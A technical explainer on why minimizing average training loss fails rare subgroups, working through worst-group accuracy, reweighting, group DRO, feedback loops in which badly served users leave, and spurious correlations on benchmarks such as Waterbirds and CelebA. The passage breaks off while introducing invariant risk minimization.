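# How minimizing average training loss fails rare subgroups, picks up confounded patterns and overfits

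## Average training loss, subgroups and worst-group accuracy

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is the standard way to train a classifier, a program that gives each input, such as a photograph or a pair of sentences, one label from a fixed list. ERM adjusts the program's parameters to make the average loss over a set of examples labelled by people as small as possible. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. A model trained this way can do well on average but misclassify most members of a small subgroup. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) still describes that gap as a persistent obstacle to using models where reliability on subgroups matters.

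The gap between average and worst-group accuracy can have at least three causes. A rare subgroup contributes little to the average loss. A model can also lower that loss by relying on a property that accompanies the label but doesn't determine it, such as the water behind a duck. And a large model can memorize its few rare training examples without learning a rule that covers new ones. These causes have much the same effect on new data, so telling them apart takes some definitions.

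### Loss, risk and the ERM objective

Let $x$ be an input, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The loss $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ is a non-negative number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The simplest version, the 0–1 loss, equals 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. Neural networks usually train on a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label.

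What a developer wants to be small is the risk, the expected loss on a fresh example from the distribution $P$ that the model will meet:

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(\theta; x, y)]$$

Because $P$ is unknown, we replace the expectation with the average over $n$ training examples and minimize that average. Vapnik states this principle in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, a paper from the early 1990s.

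$$\hat R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i), \qquad \hat\theta_{\mathrm{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \hat R(\theta)$$

The basic justification for minimizing average training loss is the law of large numbers. If the training examples are independent draws from $P$, their average loss for any fixed $\theta$ approaches $R(\theta)$ as $n$ grows. With 4,795 examples and the 0–1 loss, the standard error of the average is at most 0.7 percentage points.

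But ERM picks $\theta$ after looking at the data, and among a great many candidates some will have a low training average by luck. So Vapnik asks for something stronger, uniform convergence: the largest difference between $\hat R$ and $R$ over all candidate parameters has to shrink to zero. For classification he bounds that difference. With probability at least $1-\eta$, every $\theta$ satisfies

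$$R(\theta) < \hat R(\theta) + \sqrt{\frac{h\,(\ln(2n/h) + 1) - \ln\eta}{n}}$$

where $h$, the VC-dimension, is the largest number of points that the family of models can label in every possible way. When $n$ is large relative to $h$ the square root is negligible. When it is not, even a training error of zero guarantees little.

The guarantee applies to an average over $P$, not to any particular part of $P$, and it no longer applies if the new data come from a different distribution.

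### The average as a sum over groups

Suppose someone divides the data in advance into groups, usually one for each combination of label and attribute: waterbirds on land, waterbirds on water, and so on. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write the training distribution as a mixture $P = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g$, where $\alpha_g$ is the share of group $g$ and $P_g$ the distribution within it. The risk then splits the same way:

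$$R(\theta) = \sum_g \alpha_g R_g(\theta)$$

The training average splits likewise, with $n_g/n$ in place of $\alpha_g$ for a group of $n_g$ examples.

No term in the sum is negative, so $R_g \le R/\alpha_g$. This bound is all we can infer about a single group from a low average. If the average error is 1.2%, a group that makes up half the data has an error of at most 2.4%, but a group that makes up 1.2% of the data could have an error of 100%.

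### Three running datasets

Much of the research uses the same few datasets. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of them, Waterbirds, and defined the groups for two more. The training counts below come from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023).

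| Dataset | Label | Attribute | Training examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (4,795) | landbird | land background | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| | landbird | water background | 184 | 3.8% |
| | waterbird | water background | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| | waterbird | land background | 56 | 1.2% |
| CelebA (162,770) | not blond | female | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| | not blond | male | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| | blond | female | 22,880 | 14.1% |
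| | blond | male | 1,387 | 0.9% |
| MultiNLI (206,175) | contradiction | no negation | 57,498 | 27.9% |
| | contradiction | negation | 11,158 | 5.4% |
| | entailment | no negation | 67,376 | 32.7% |
| | entailment | negation | 1,521 | 0.7% |
| | neutral | no negation | 66,630 | 32.3% |
| | neutral | negation | 1,992 | 1.0% |

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of ocean, lake, bamboo forest or broadleaf forest. In the training set, they matched bird to background 95% of the time. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other birds count as landbirds. *MaskTune* (2022) reports that some landbirds are labeled as waterbirds because their species names are similar, and offers a corrected version. A handful of such mistakes would matter in a group of 56 images.

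In CelebA, the model is given a photograph of a celebrity's face and predicts whether the hair is blond. In MultiNLI, it is given two sentences and classifies the second as following from the first (entailment), contradicting it, or doing neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", words that crowdworkers tended to use when writing contradictions for the dataset.

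A model that mislabels all 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set but labels every other image correctly has an average accuracy of 98.8%. Failing on the entire group lowers average accuracy by 56/4,795, or about 1.2 percentage points. The same calculation gives 0.85 points for blond men and 0.74 for entailments with a negation word.

Average accuracy on Waterbirds depends on how the groups are weighted. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so waterbirds on land make up 642 of 5,794 images, and misclassifying them all would lower the unweighted average by 11 points. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the test set this way to have enough rare images for a reliable measurement. They then weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set, which reduces the drop to 1.2 points.

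### Core features and spurious attributes

A core feature is a property of the input that determines the label in every group, such as the bird's shape. A spurious attribute, such as the background, accompanies the label in most training examples but does not determine it.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, use a small model of such data that makes the difference exact. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is a list of numbers

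$$x = [\,B a,\; y,\; \delta\,]$$

The entry $y$ is the core feature. The attribute $a$ equals $y$ with probability $\rho$, which is between 0.5 and 1, and equals $-y$ otherwise. The constant $B \ge 1$ sets how strongly the attribute appears in the input. The rest of the input, $\delta$, is random noise unrelated to the label. At $\rho = 0.5$ the attribute would carry no information about the label, and at $\rho = 0.95$ it matches the label 19 times in 20. Examples with $a = y$ form the majority groups, and those with $a = -y$ form the minority groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses the same convention.

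A "minority" group here is one that goes against the usual pattern, and it is not always small. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) counts blond men and non-blond women as CelebA's two minority groups, although non-blond women are the largest group in the dataset. A group can also be rare when no misleading attribute is involved. Yang and colleagues call this case attribute imbalance and distinguish it from spurious correlation.

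An association between attribute and label can come from a common cause, which is called confounding. In ordinary wildlife photographs, for example, habitat influences both which bird is present and what is behind it. An association can also come from how someone selected or assembled the data, as in Waterbirds, where the builders set the 95% figure. ERM uses only the examples, so the same examples give the same training objective however the association arose.

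### Measuring the worst group, and training for it

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest test accuracy that a model reaches on any of the defined groups:

$$\mathrm{WGA}(\theta) = \min_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i = g} \mathbf{1}[f_\theta(x_i) = y_i]$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the predicted label, the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the prediction is right, and the counts refer to the test set. Worst-group accuracy is noisier than average accuracy because it is computed from fewer examples. CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men, so the standard error of the model's accuracy on them can be as high as 3.7 percentage points.

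The generalization gap is the difference between loss on new data and loss on training data. Each group has its own gap, $\delta_g = R_g(\theta) - \hat R_g(\theta)$, and the overall gap is again a sum weighted by the groups' shares (exactly so when the training shares equal $\alpha_g$). If accuracy on waterbirds on land fell by 40 points between training and new images, the overall accuracy gap would widen by less than half a point. Sagawa and colleagues roughly estimate the size of $\delta_g$ as $C/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $C$ is a tunable constant. This estimate is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

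Two changes to the objective give rare groups more say, and both need a group label for every training example. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by one over its group's share, $w_g = n/n_g$:

$$\hat R_{\mathrm{rw}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{g_i}\,\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) = \sum_g \hat R_g(\theta)$$

Weighting each example by the inverse of its group's share of the training data makes every group count equally. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land gets a weight of 85.6 and a landbird on land gets 1.4. Drawing training examples from each group with equal probability has the same effect in expectation. Subsampling balances the groups by discarding examples until every group is the size of the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) recommends trying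 subsampling before anything else.

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the loss of whichever group is worst off:

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \max_g \hat R_g(\theta)$$

The group DRO algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a running weight for each group, raises it when the group's loss is high, and scales each parameter update by the weight of the example's group. Reweighting, by contrast, fixes its weights before training starts.

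Two hypothetical rules for classifying Waterbirds show how the objectives can rank the same rules differently. The first uses only the background. It is right on both majority groups and wrong on both minority groups, so its overall error is 240/4,795, or 5.0%. The second uses the bird's shape and has a 6% error in every group. ERM selects the background rule because its overall error is lower. Reweighting the groups equally gives the background rule a 50% error and the shape rule 6%, so reweighting selects the shape rule. Group DRO also selects the shape rule, because its worst-group error is 6%, compared with 100% for the background rule.

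Reweighting and group DRO can also select different rules. Suppose one rule errs on 2% of each of three groups and 26% of the fourth, and another errs on 10% of each group. Reweighting selects the first, which has the lower mean error across groups (8% against 10%), while group DRO selects the second, which has the lower worst-group error (10% against 26%). For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that some set of fixed weights would lead to the group DRO solution, but finding those weights requires solving the group DRO problem anyway. For non-convex losses, the relevant case for neural networks, they construct an example in which no fixed weights lead to that solution.

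Group DRO protects against changes in the groups' proportions but not against changes within the groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that leading methods fail when the minority group itself differs between training and test data. Neither objective makes much difference for an overparameterized model, one large enough to classify every training example correctly. When the loss is close to zero on every example, it is also close to zero in every group, so the same parameters nearly minimize all three objectives.

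### Telling the three failures apart

On the same data, a model trained with ERM can fit all of the rare group's training examples or misclassify most of them. When Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds with ERM, worst-group training accuracy was 100% under standard settings and 35.7% under a penalty strong enough to prevent a perfect fit.

Low training accuracy on a rare group rules out overfitting as the main problem, but the cause could still be the group's small weight in the average loss or a confounded pattern. Comparing the group with an equally rare one in which the attribute agrees with the label would help distinguish the two. High training accuracy is also ambiguous, because a large network can apply the background rule to the majority and memorize the exceptions, as *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* describes. Since these failures can occur together, the table describes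 each one acting alone.

Collecting more data from the same source does not change the group proportions. Ten times as many Waterbirds images would include about 560 waterbirds on land and about 35,000 landbirds on land. The extra data reduces overfitting, but slowly. If the generalization gap follows $C/\sqrt{n_g}$, halving it takes four times the data. Whether more data stops the model from relying on a confounded pattern depends on the core feature. If the model can extract that feature perfectly, the rule with the lowest risk uses it, and enough data should favour that rule. If the feature is noisy or the model extracts it poorly, using the confounded attribute still lowers the average loss at any sample size.

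| Failure | Training accuracy on the rare group | Would more data from the same source cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Small weight | Low, because fitting the group would raise the loss elsewhere by more than it saves | No; the group's share of the average stays the same |
| Confounded pattern | Low, and often below chance, because the attribute points to the wrong label | Not while the attribute still adds information to what the model can read from the core feature |
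| Overfitting | Near 100%, with much lower accuracy on new examples | Largely, once enough of the new examples belong to the group |

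## How averaging gives rare groups little influence on the model

A rare group's small share of the average loss matters only when no single setting of the parameters minimizes every group's loss. If one did, it would also minimize the average, whatever the groups' shares. Groups conflict when the model is too simple for the task, when a strong penalty on the parameters limits how well a large network can fit the training data (as in the Waterbirds run with 35.7% worst-group training accuracy), or when the input doesn't distinguish the groups.

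### A group's pull on each update

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The gradient $\nabla R(\theta)$ lists how steeply the loss rises with each parameter, and every update moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Because the risk is a sum over groups weighted by their shares, the gradient is too. With step size $s$:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - s\sum_g \alpha_g \nabla R_g(\theta)$$

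A group's pull on the update is therefore its share of the data times the average gradient of its examples. Training settles where the pulls cancel, which for two groups means

$$\alpha_{\min}\nabla R_{\min}(\theta) = -\,\alpha_{\text{maj}}\nabla R_{\text{maj}}(\theta)$$

A group with 5% of the data balances the other 95% only if its average gradient is 19 times as large. So the parameters settle where a small change would lower the minority's average loss 19 times as much as it would raise the majority's.

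Training programs usually estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples. A batch of 128 Waterbirds images contains an average of 1.5 waterbirds on land, and about 22% of batches contain none. Over many batches, the group's contribution to the gradient still averages out to its share of the training data times the group's average gradient.

How much a large error can make up for a group's small share of the data depends on the loss. Under squared loss, the gradient grows with the error. Under absolute loss, it has the same size for every error, so when two groups push a prediction in opposite directions, the larger group determines the prediction. Under cross-entropy, an example's gradient with respect to the model's raw score is the difference between the predicted probability and the correct one, which can't exceed 1. Suppose the model is completely wrong about all 56 waterbirds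 on land. If the other images push the same score the other way, an average difference of 0.012 on them is enough to cancel the group's gradient.

### Predicting one number for everyone

Suppose a model has to predict a single number for everybody, under squared loss. The right answer is 0 for 95% of people and 10 for the other 5%. The average loss is

$$R(\theta) = 0.95\,\theta^2 + 0.05\,(\theta - 10)^2$$

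The slope of the average loss is $1.9\,\theta + 0.1\,(\theta - 10) = 2\theta - 1$, which is zero at $\theta = 0.5$, so ERM gives this value. The majority's loss is then $0.5^2 = 0.25$, the minority's is $9.5^2 = 90.25$, and the average is 4.75.

At $\theta = 0.5$, the average loss can't go any lower, even though the minority accounts for 95% of what remains. A small increase in $\theta$ would lower each minority member's loss at a rate of 19 and raise each majority member's at a rate of 1, but the majority has 19 times as many people, so the two effects cancel in the average.

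Minimizing the larger of the two groups' losses gives an answer of 5, where each group has a loss of 25. If training then switched back to the average loss, the majority would push the answer down with a gradient of magnitude $0.95 \times 10 = 9.5$, while the minority would push it up with a gradient of magnitude 0.5.

Under squared loss, ERM predicts $10\alpha$ for a minority share $\alpha$, and the minority's loss is $((1-\alpha)/\alpha)^2$ times the majority's. This is 361 times at a share of 5% and 9,801 times at 1%. Under absolute loss, ERM predicts 0, and the minority has no effect on the prediction.

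These results depend on the model predicting the same number for everyone. If group membership were an input, the model could predict 0 for one group and 10 for the other, with no loss. Even then, the minority's small share of the data would slow training for that group. If both predictions start at 5 and the step size is 0.1, each update closes 19% of the majority's remaining error but only 1% of the minority's. The majority's prediction comes within 0.05 of the right answer after 22 updates, while the minority's takes 459.

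*When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) develops a general theory of this kind of delay. It shows that when groups differ in both size and variance, a model trained on all the data stays close to a "stereotypical" one that neglects the minority's own features, and it gives a lower bound on the additional training required. The experiments cover tabular data and images.

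*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) applies the same reasoning to automated scoring of students' answers. English language learners who deserve a high score often write in ways that are valid but rare in the training data, and the model tends to score them too low. The paper measures this as bias amplification, which is the gap between the two groups' high-score rates in the model's output minus the same gap in the labelled data. If 40% of other students and 30% of learners deserved high scores, but the model gave them to 40% and 22%, the gap would grow from 10 to 18 percentage points, an amplification of 8 points.

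### The price in average loss

Moving the answer from 0.5 to 5 lowers each minority member's loss by 65.25 and raises each majority member's loss by 24.75. The average loss rises from 4.75 to 25. The first part of the move raises the average much less, because the average loss at any answer $\theta$ equals $4.75 + (\theta - 0.5)^2$. At $\theta = 1.5$, the average is only 1 point above its minimum, while each minority member's loss has already fallen by 18 points. So a developer can reduce a rare group's loss considerably with little increase in the average, even where making the groups' losses equal would raise the average a lot.

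The average loss also depends on who uses the model. The figure of 4.75 assumes that 5% of users belong to the minority. If more than 27.5% did, an answer of 5 would have the lower average loss as well.

*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) studies one shared predictor that minimizes a weighted sum of two groups' risks, and finds that estimation error from a finite sample can redistribute risk between them. Suppose a sample of 100 people includes 8 from the minority instead of 5. ERM then predicts 0.8, the minority's loss falls to 84.64, the majority's rises to 0.64 and the average rises to 4.84. Estimation error can't reduce the weighted total below its minimum, but it can reduce one group's risk. In the paper's regression model, the expected increase in risk from estimation error is the same for both groups when their inputs have the same covariance, even if the groups differ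 in size. In that case, the rare group's disadvantage comes from its weight in the objective, not from noisier estimation.

### Worst-case training as training on a different mixture

Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, illustrate the conflict with a linear support vector machine. The majority and the minority each have their own boundary between two classes, but the model can separate the classes with only one straight line. ERM classifies 97% of the majority correctly and 58% of the minority, which is not much better than guessing. Training for the worse-off group gives 83% for the majority and 82% for the minority.

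*Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (2021), an earlier version of the work, describes this as a rise in average accuracy from 77.5% to 82.5%. Those figures are averages that count the two groups equally. If we weight the groups by size, ERM has the higher average whenever the majority makes up more than about 63% of the population. With a 90% majority, average accuracy would fall from 93.1% under ERM to 82.9%.

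Their main result connects the two kinds of training. For a finite set of groups with differentiable expected losses, at any local minimum of the worst group's loss there are non-negative weights, adding up to one, that make the groups' weighted gradients cancel. Otherwise, some small change to the parameters would lower every group's loss, and therefore the worst loss, so the point could not be a minimum. In the one-number example, the gradients at $\theta = 5$ are 10 and −10, so equal weights cancel them, and ERM on a training set split evenly between the groups gives 5.

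For infinite families of distributions, the result also requires that the distributions keep almost all their probability within a common bounded region, and that the gradient be bounded and vary smoothly.

When the losses are convex, a point where their weighted gradients cancel is guaranteed to minimize the reweighted average, consistent with the result of Sagawa and colleagues. This guarantee does not extend to non-convex losses. Słowik and Bottou give an example with two losses for a single parameter $w$, $\tanh(1+w)$ and $\tanh(1-w)$, each with a tiny quadratic term added. The larger of the two is smallest at $w = 0$, where both are about 0.76. But $w = 0$ is a local maximum of their equal mixture, so gradient descent on the mixture would move away from it. Słowik and Bottou expect such cases to be rare in overparameterized networks, but say a definite claim needs more evidence. Reweighting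 makes little difference in those networks anyway once every training loss is near zero.

The theorem says that suitable weights exist, but they depend on how the developer compares losses across groups. Słowik and Bottou make that choice explicit by subtracting a calibration constant $r_g$ from each group's loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_g\,\bigl[R_g(\theta) - r_g\bigr]$$

They also prove a converse, that any local minimum of a weighted average is a local minimum of this calibrated problem if each $r_g$ equals the group's loss at that point. So the ERM answer of 0.5 also solves the worst-case problem for a developer who accepts a loss of 0.25 in the majority and 90.25 in the minority.

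Leaving the constants out is sometimes a bad choice. Suppose that poor measurements scatter the minority's values around 10 with a variance of 100, so no prediction can bring the group's loss below 100. Uncalibrated worst-case training then predicts 10, which raises the majority's loss to 100 and removes none of the noise. Subtracting the unavoidable 100 from the minority's loss brings the prediction back to 5, where the majority's loss is 25 and the minority's is 125.

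Słowik and Bottou therefore recommend first training on each group separately and using the best loss reached as that group's constant. If that loss is already unacceptable for some group, worst-case training on all the groups together can't fix it, and the developer should look for better data or a better model. They also warn against merely making the model worse for the majority, since a speech recognizer that works too poorly for anyone to use doesn't help speakers with minority accents.

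### When badly served users leave

A group's share of the data can also change over time. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) study what happens when a company keeps retraining a model on data from its own users. They use the term "representation disparity" for when a model has a low average loss overall but a high average loss on some group because that group's share is small. Users with high losses are more likely to leave, so the group's share shrinks and the next model serves it even worse.

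In their model, group $k$ has an expected number of users $\lambda_k$, which changes from one round of training to the next:

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\bigl(R_k(\theta^{(t)})\bigr) + b_k$$

Here $\nu$ is the fraction of users who stay, which decreases as the group's risk increases, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. The company trains the next model on the users who stayed and the newcomers.

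Even a perfectly fair start can be unstable. Take $K$ groups of equal size and equal risk $R$, and a strongly convex loss. Rearranged, the sufficient condition for instability that Hashimoto and colleagues derive is

$$\nu(R) + \frac{|\nu'(R)|\,\rho}{K} > 1$$

The left side is the factor by which the fastest-growing small imbalance between the groups changes each round. Its first term is the part of the imbalance that carries over because old users stay. The second term is the part that retraining adds. It depends on how sharply users react to a change in risk and on $\rho$, which measures how strongly a shift in the groups' shares changes their risks. Formally, $\rho$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\nabla L\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L^\top$, where the rows of $\nabla L$ are the groups' gradients and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average risk.

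The example is again the prediction of one number under squared loss, with one group at −1 and the other at 1. When the groups are the same size, ERM predicts 0 and each group has a loss of 1. The gradients are 2 and −2 and the second derivative is 2, so $\rho = 4$. If $\nu(R) = e^{-R}$, about 37% of users stay each round, and a small imbalance is multiplied by $0.37 + 0.37 \times 4/2 = 1.10$ each round, so it doubles about every seven rounds. The only other fixed points are those where the model predicts the mean of a single group.

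Faster departures can shrink an imbalance. If $\nu(R) = e^{-2R}$, only 14% of users stay, so most of the data comes from newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers. The factor is then 0.68, so the imbalance dies out. But under absolute loss, no retention function helps, because the prediction jumps to the larger group as soon as the sizes differ.

Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classification task with two groups. Each group began with 1,000 users and gained 1,000 per round. Users left in proportion to the error rate. One straight boundary classified both groups well, but the best boundary for either group alone classified the other with only 50% accuracy. With ERM, chance differences between the groups built up, and in most runs the accuracy of the group that fell behind dropped quickly after about 300 rounds.

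Their remedy is a form of distributionally robust optimization that needs no group labels. Companies often lack such labels, and sometimes the law is the reason: US lenders may not ask applicants about race except to show that they comply with anti-discrimination rules, as Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong point out in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020). The method minimizes the highest expected loss over all distributions within a set distance of the training data. If the distance is large enough for the smallest group's share, that loss is an upper bound on every group's risk. In practice the program picks a threshold $c$, ignores examples with a loss below it, and minimizes the average squared excess of the others:

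$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max\bigl(\ell(\theta;x,y) - c,\; 0\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

In the earlier example, with 95% of people at 0 and 5% at 10, a threshold of 20 gives an answer of about 4.54, with losses of 20.6 for the majority and 29.8 for the minority. That is close to the worst-case answer of 5, and the program found it without group labels. In the classification task, the method kept accuracy at about 80%, and at 75% for a group that made up only 1% of the data.

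In the second experiment, which involved people, Hashimoto and colleagues trained simple next-word predictors on 366,361 tweets. African-American English made up 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% of the tweets, and Standard-American English made up the rest. For each mix, they trained one predictor with ERM and one with the robust method. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then retyped ten tweets in one of the two dialects with the help of one of the ten predictors. Afterwards, the workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and answered whether they would use such a system again. The researchers planned to collect 1,000 responses.

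The researchers fed these answers into the retention model to simulate repeated retraining. For the minority dialect, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85, but it did slightly worse for the majority dialect. This is decent evidence that the training objective affects whether people want to keep using a system, but weaker evidence for the whole feedback loop, because the workers were copying assigned tweets, retention was a yes-or-no survey answer, and nobody actually left a service. Workers' comments also suggested that they valued completed slang more than completed common words, so the training loss imperfectly measured what they cared about.

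*Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) extends this line of work to several learners. In its model, subpopulations shift their participation towards whichever learner has the lower risk for them, so a group that one company serves badly may still appear in another company's data.

### Average or worst-off

Developers still have to decide which objective they should want. Hashimoto and colleagues defend theirs by analogy with the political philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which favours the arrangement that is best for the worst-off group. Rawls argued partly that such an arrangement is stable because minorities have a reason to support it. The retention model makes that argument concrete, since people who get good service stay and keep contributing data.

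They concede that their position inherits the standard objections to Rawls. One is extreme risk aversion. In the one-number example, 95 people out of 100 each accept an extra loss of 24.75 so that five can each save 65.25, and the total loss goes from 475 to 2,500. Another objection is that the "worst-off group" can be an abstraction that matches no actual demographic group or individual. The economist John Harsanyi proposed an alternative, a utilitarianism with diminishing returns, in which a gain counts for more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Minimizing the average of the squared losses is a simple version of this idea, and its results fall between the other two:

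| What training minimizes | Answer | Majority loss | Minority loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.5 | 0.25 | 90.25 | 4.75 |
| Average of the squared losses | 2.7 | 7.4 | 52.9 | 9.7 |
| Worse group's loss | 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Hashimoto and colleagues leave the philosophical question open. The calibration constants of Słowik and Bottou don't settle it either, but a developer who uses them has to write down which losses are acceptable for whom.

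A more technical objection is that outliers are hard to tell apart from minorities, since both can have high losses. Classical robust statistics discards examples with unusually high losses because they are often mistakes. A method that identifies minorities by their high losses gives these examples more weight, so noise or an adversary can have a large influence on the model. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge this and call it an open question whether an algorithm can protect unknown groups and resist outliers at the same time.

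Duchi and colleagues partly answer this by looking for inputs whose expected loss is high and disregarding high losses that come from chance. In their example, 85% of the points scatter widely around a rising line and 15% lie exactly on a falling one, and the model can fit only one straight line through the origin. The line that fits the majority has an average loss of 1 on the minority and about 0.8 on the majority, where all of the loss is noise. A method that selects points by their observed loss mostly picks noisy majority points. Averaging the loss over the possible labels for each input removes the noise, so the minority stands out.

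Estimating an expected loss requires either several labels for the same input, for instance from different annotators, or an assumption that similar inputs have similar expected losses. Using the expected loss deals with random noise, but it doesn't help much against someone who consistently mislabels a whole region of inputs, because the expected loss there is high.

Hashimoto and colleagues also advise against using their method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the high-loss examples it singles out may not correspond to the groups that have suffered discrimination in the past.

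## How confounding makes a misleading attribute useful for the average

The minority in the one-number example did badly only because it was small. When the input also contains an attribute that points to the wrong label for the minority, a model can do worse than chance on that group.

### Common causes and selection

An attribute can accompany a label because both have a common cause, as when habitat determines the background of a wildlife photograph and influences which birds appear in it. Suppose half the photographs in a collection come from wetlands, where 95% of the birds are waterbirds, and half from woodland, where 5% are. If the background always shows the habitat, it matches the label in 95% of the photographs, although neither affects the other.

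Selection can produce the same agreement without a common cause. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a set of animal pictures in which, because of selection bias, most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. Suppose that cows and camels each spend half their time on grass and half on sand, and that an editor keeps every picture of a cow on grass or a camel on sand but only one in 19 of the others. Animal and background are unrelated in the world, but they agree in 95% of the pictures the editor keeps.

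Now suppose the pictures are so blurred that annotators label each animal by its background, making a mistake on one picture in 20. Here the background causes the label, and the two again agree 95% of the time.

In all three cases, each of the two matching combinations makes up 47.5% of the data and each of the other two makes up 2.5%. If the rest of the input is also the same, each parameter setting has the same expected loss in all three, so ERM has no basis for treating them differently.

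The cases differ in that, if someone moved a cow from grass to sand, only the blurred-picture annotators would change the label. Fokoué (2026), following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, points out in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* that no amount of observational data can in general answer questions about interventions without further assumptions about causes. Even the direction of a causal link can be impossible to recover. In the model that Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyse in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, the same data are compatible with the label causing a feature and with the feature causing the label.

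### An example where infinite data doesn't help

Suppose the two labels are equally common. The model's reading of the core feature, the bird's shape, gives the right label 80% of the time, perhaps because many photographs are blurred. The attribute, the background, agrees with the label 95% of the time. Given the label, the shape reading and the background are independent, so a misleading background is no more likely when the bird's shape is hard to make out.

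| Core feature | Attribute | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 76% |
| wrong | right | 19% |
| right | wrong | 4% |
| wrong | wrong | 1% |

When the core feature and the attribute disagree, the attribute is right in 19 cases out of 23. The rule with the highest average accuracy therefore always follows the attribute. It scores 95% on average, with 100% in the majority groups and 0% in the minority groups. A rule that uses only the core feature scores 80% in every group.

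Write $c$ for the label that the core feature points to and $a$ for the one that the attribute points to, each $+1$ or $-1$. Because the two are independent given the label, their evidence adds up on the log-odds scale:

$$\ln\frac{P(y=+1\mid c,a)}{P(y=-1\mid c,a)} = c\,\ln\frac{0.80}{0.20} + a\,\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} = c\,\ln 4 + a\,\ln 19$$

The weights are about 1.39 for the core feature and 2.94 for the attribute, so the prediction follows the attribute whenever the two disagree. Logistic regression, which predicts log-odds as a weighted sum of its inputs, would learn exactly these weights from an infinite sample. A finite sample would give noisier estimates of the same weights, so more data only makes the model more likely to follow the attribute in those cases.

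With the core feature alone, the lowest possible average cross-entropy loss is 0.50. Adding the attribute lowers it to 0.16, which makes the attribute worth using when the goal is to minimize average loss. But in the minority groups, adding it raises the loss from 0.50 to 2.27, much worse than the 0.69 that a model would get by giving both labels a probability of one half.

If the core feature is instead right 99% of the time, its weight becomes $\ln 99$, or about 4.60, which is larger than the attribute's weight. The model's decision then follows the core feature, so accuracy is 99% in every group. The attribute still affects the model's confidence, which is 99.9% when the attribute and the core feature agree and 84% when they disagree. The model switches from following the attribute to following the core feature when the core feature's reliability passes the attribute's, at 95%.

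One explanation for why models rely on spurious attributes is that the core feature is only partly informative. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) describe this existing explanation in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, and show that ERM can also fail when the core feature is fully predictive.

Weighting the groups equally would fix the worst group's low accuracy in the 80% example. The attribute would then agree with the label half the time, so its weight would be $\ln 1 = 0$ and the model would be 80% accurate in every group. But someone must first identify the attribute and label the examples with it.

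### Invariant risk minimization and Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues propose a way to find unreliable attributes without labelling them. They call a correlation spurious when we don't expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Developers usually pool and shuffle data, which destroys the evidence about which correlations are stable. If 80% of cows stand on grass in pictures from one country and 90% in pictures from another, the difference suggests that grass is not part of what makes an animal a cow.

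Their method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), keeps the data in separate "environments", such as countries, time periods or measuring conditions. It looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input for which one classifier $w$ is the best possible in every training environment at once:

$$R_e(w\circ\Phi)=\min_{v}\,R_e(v\circ\Phi)\quad\text{in each training environment } e$$

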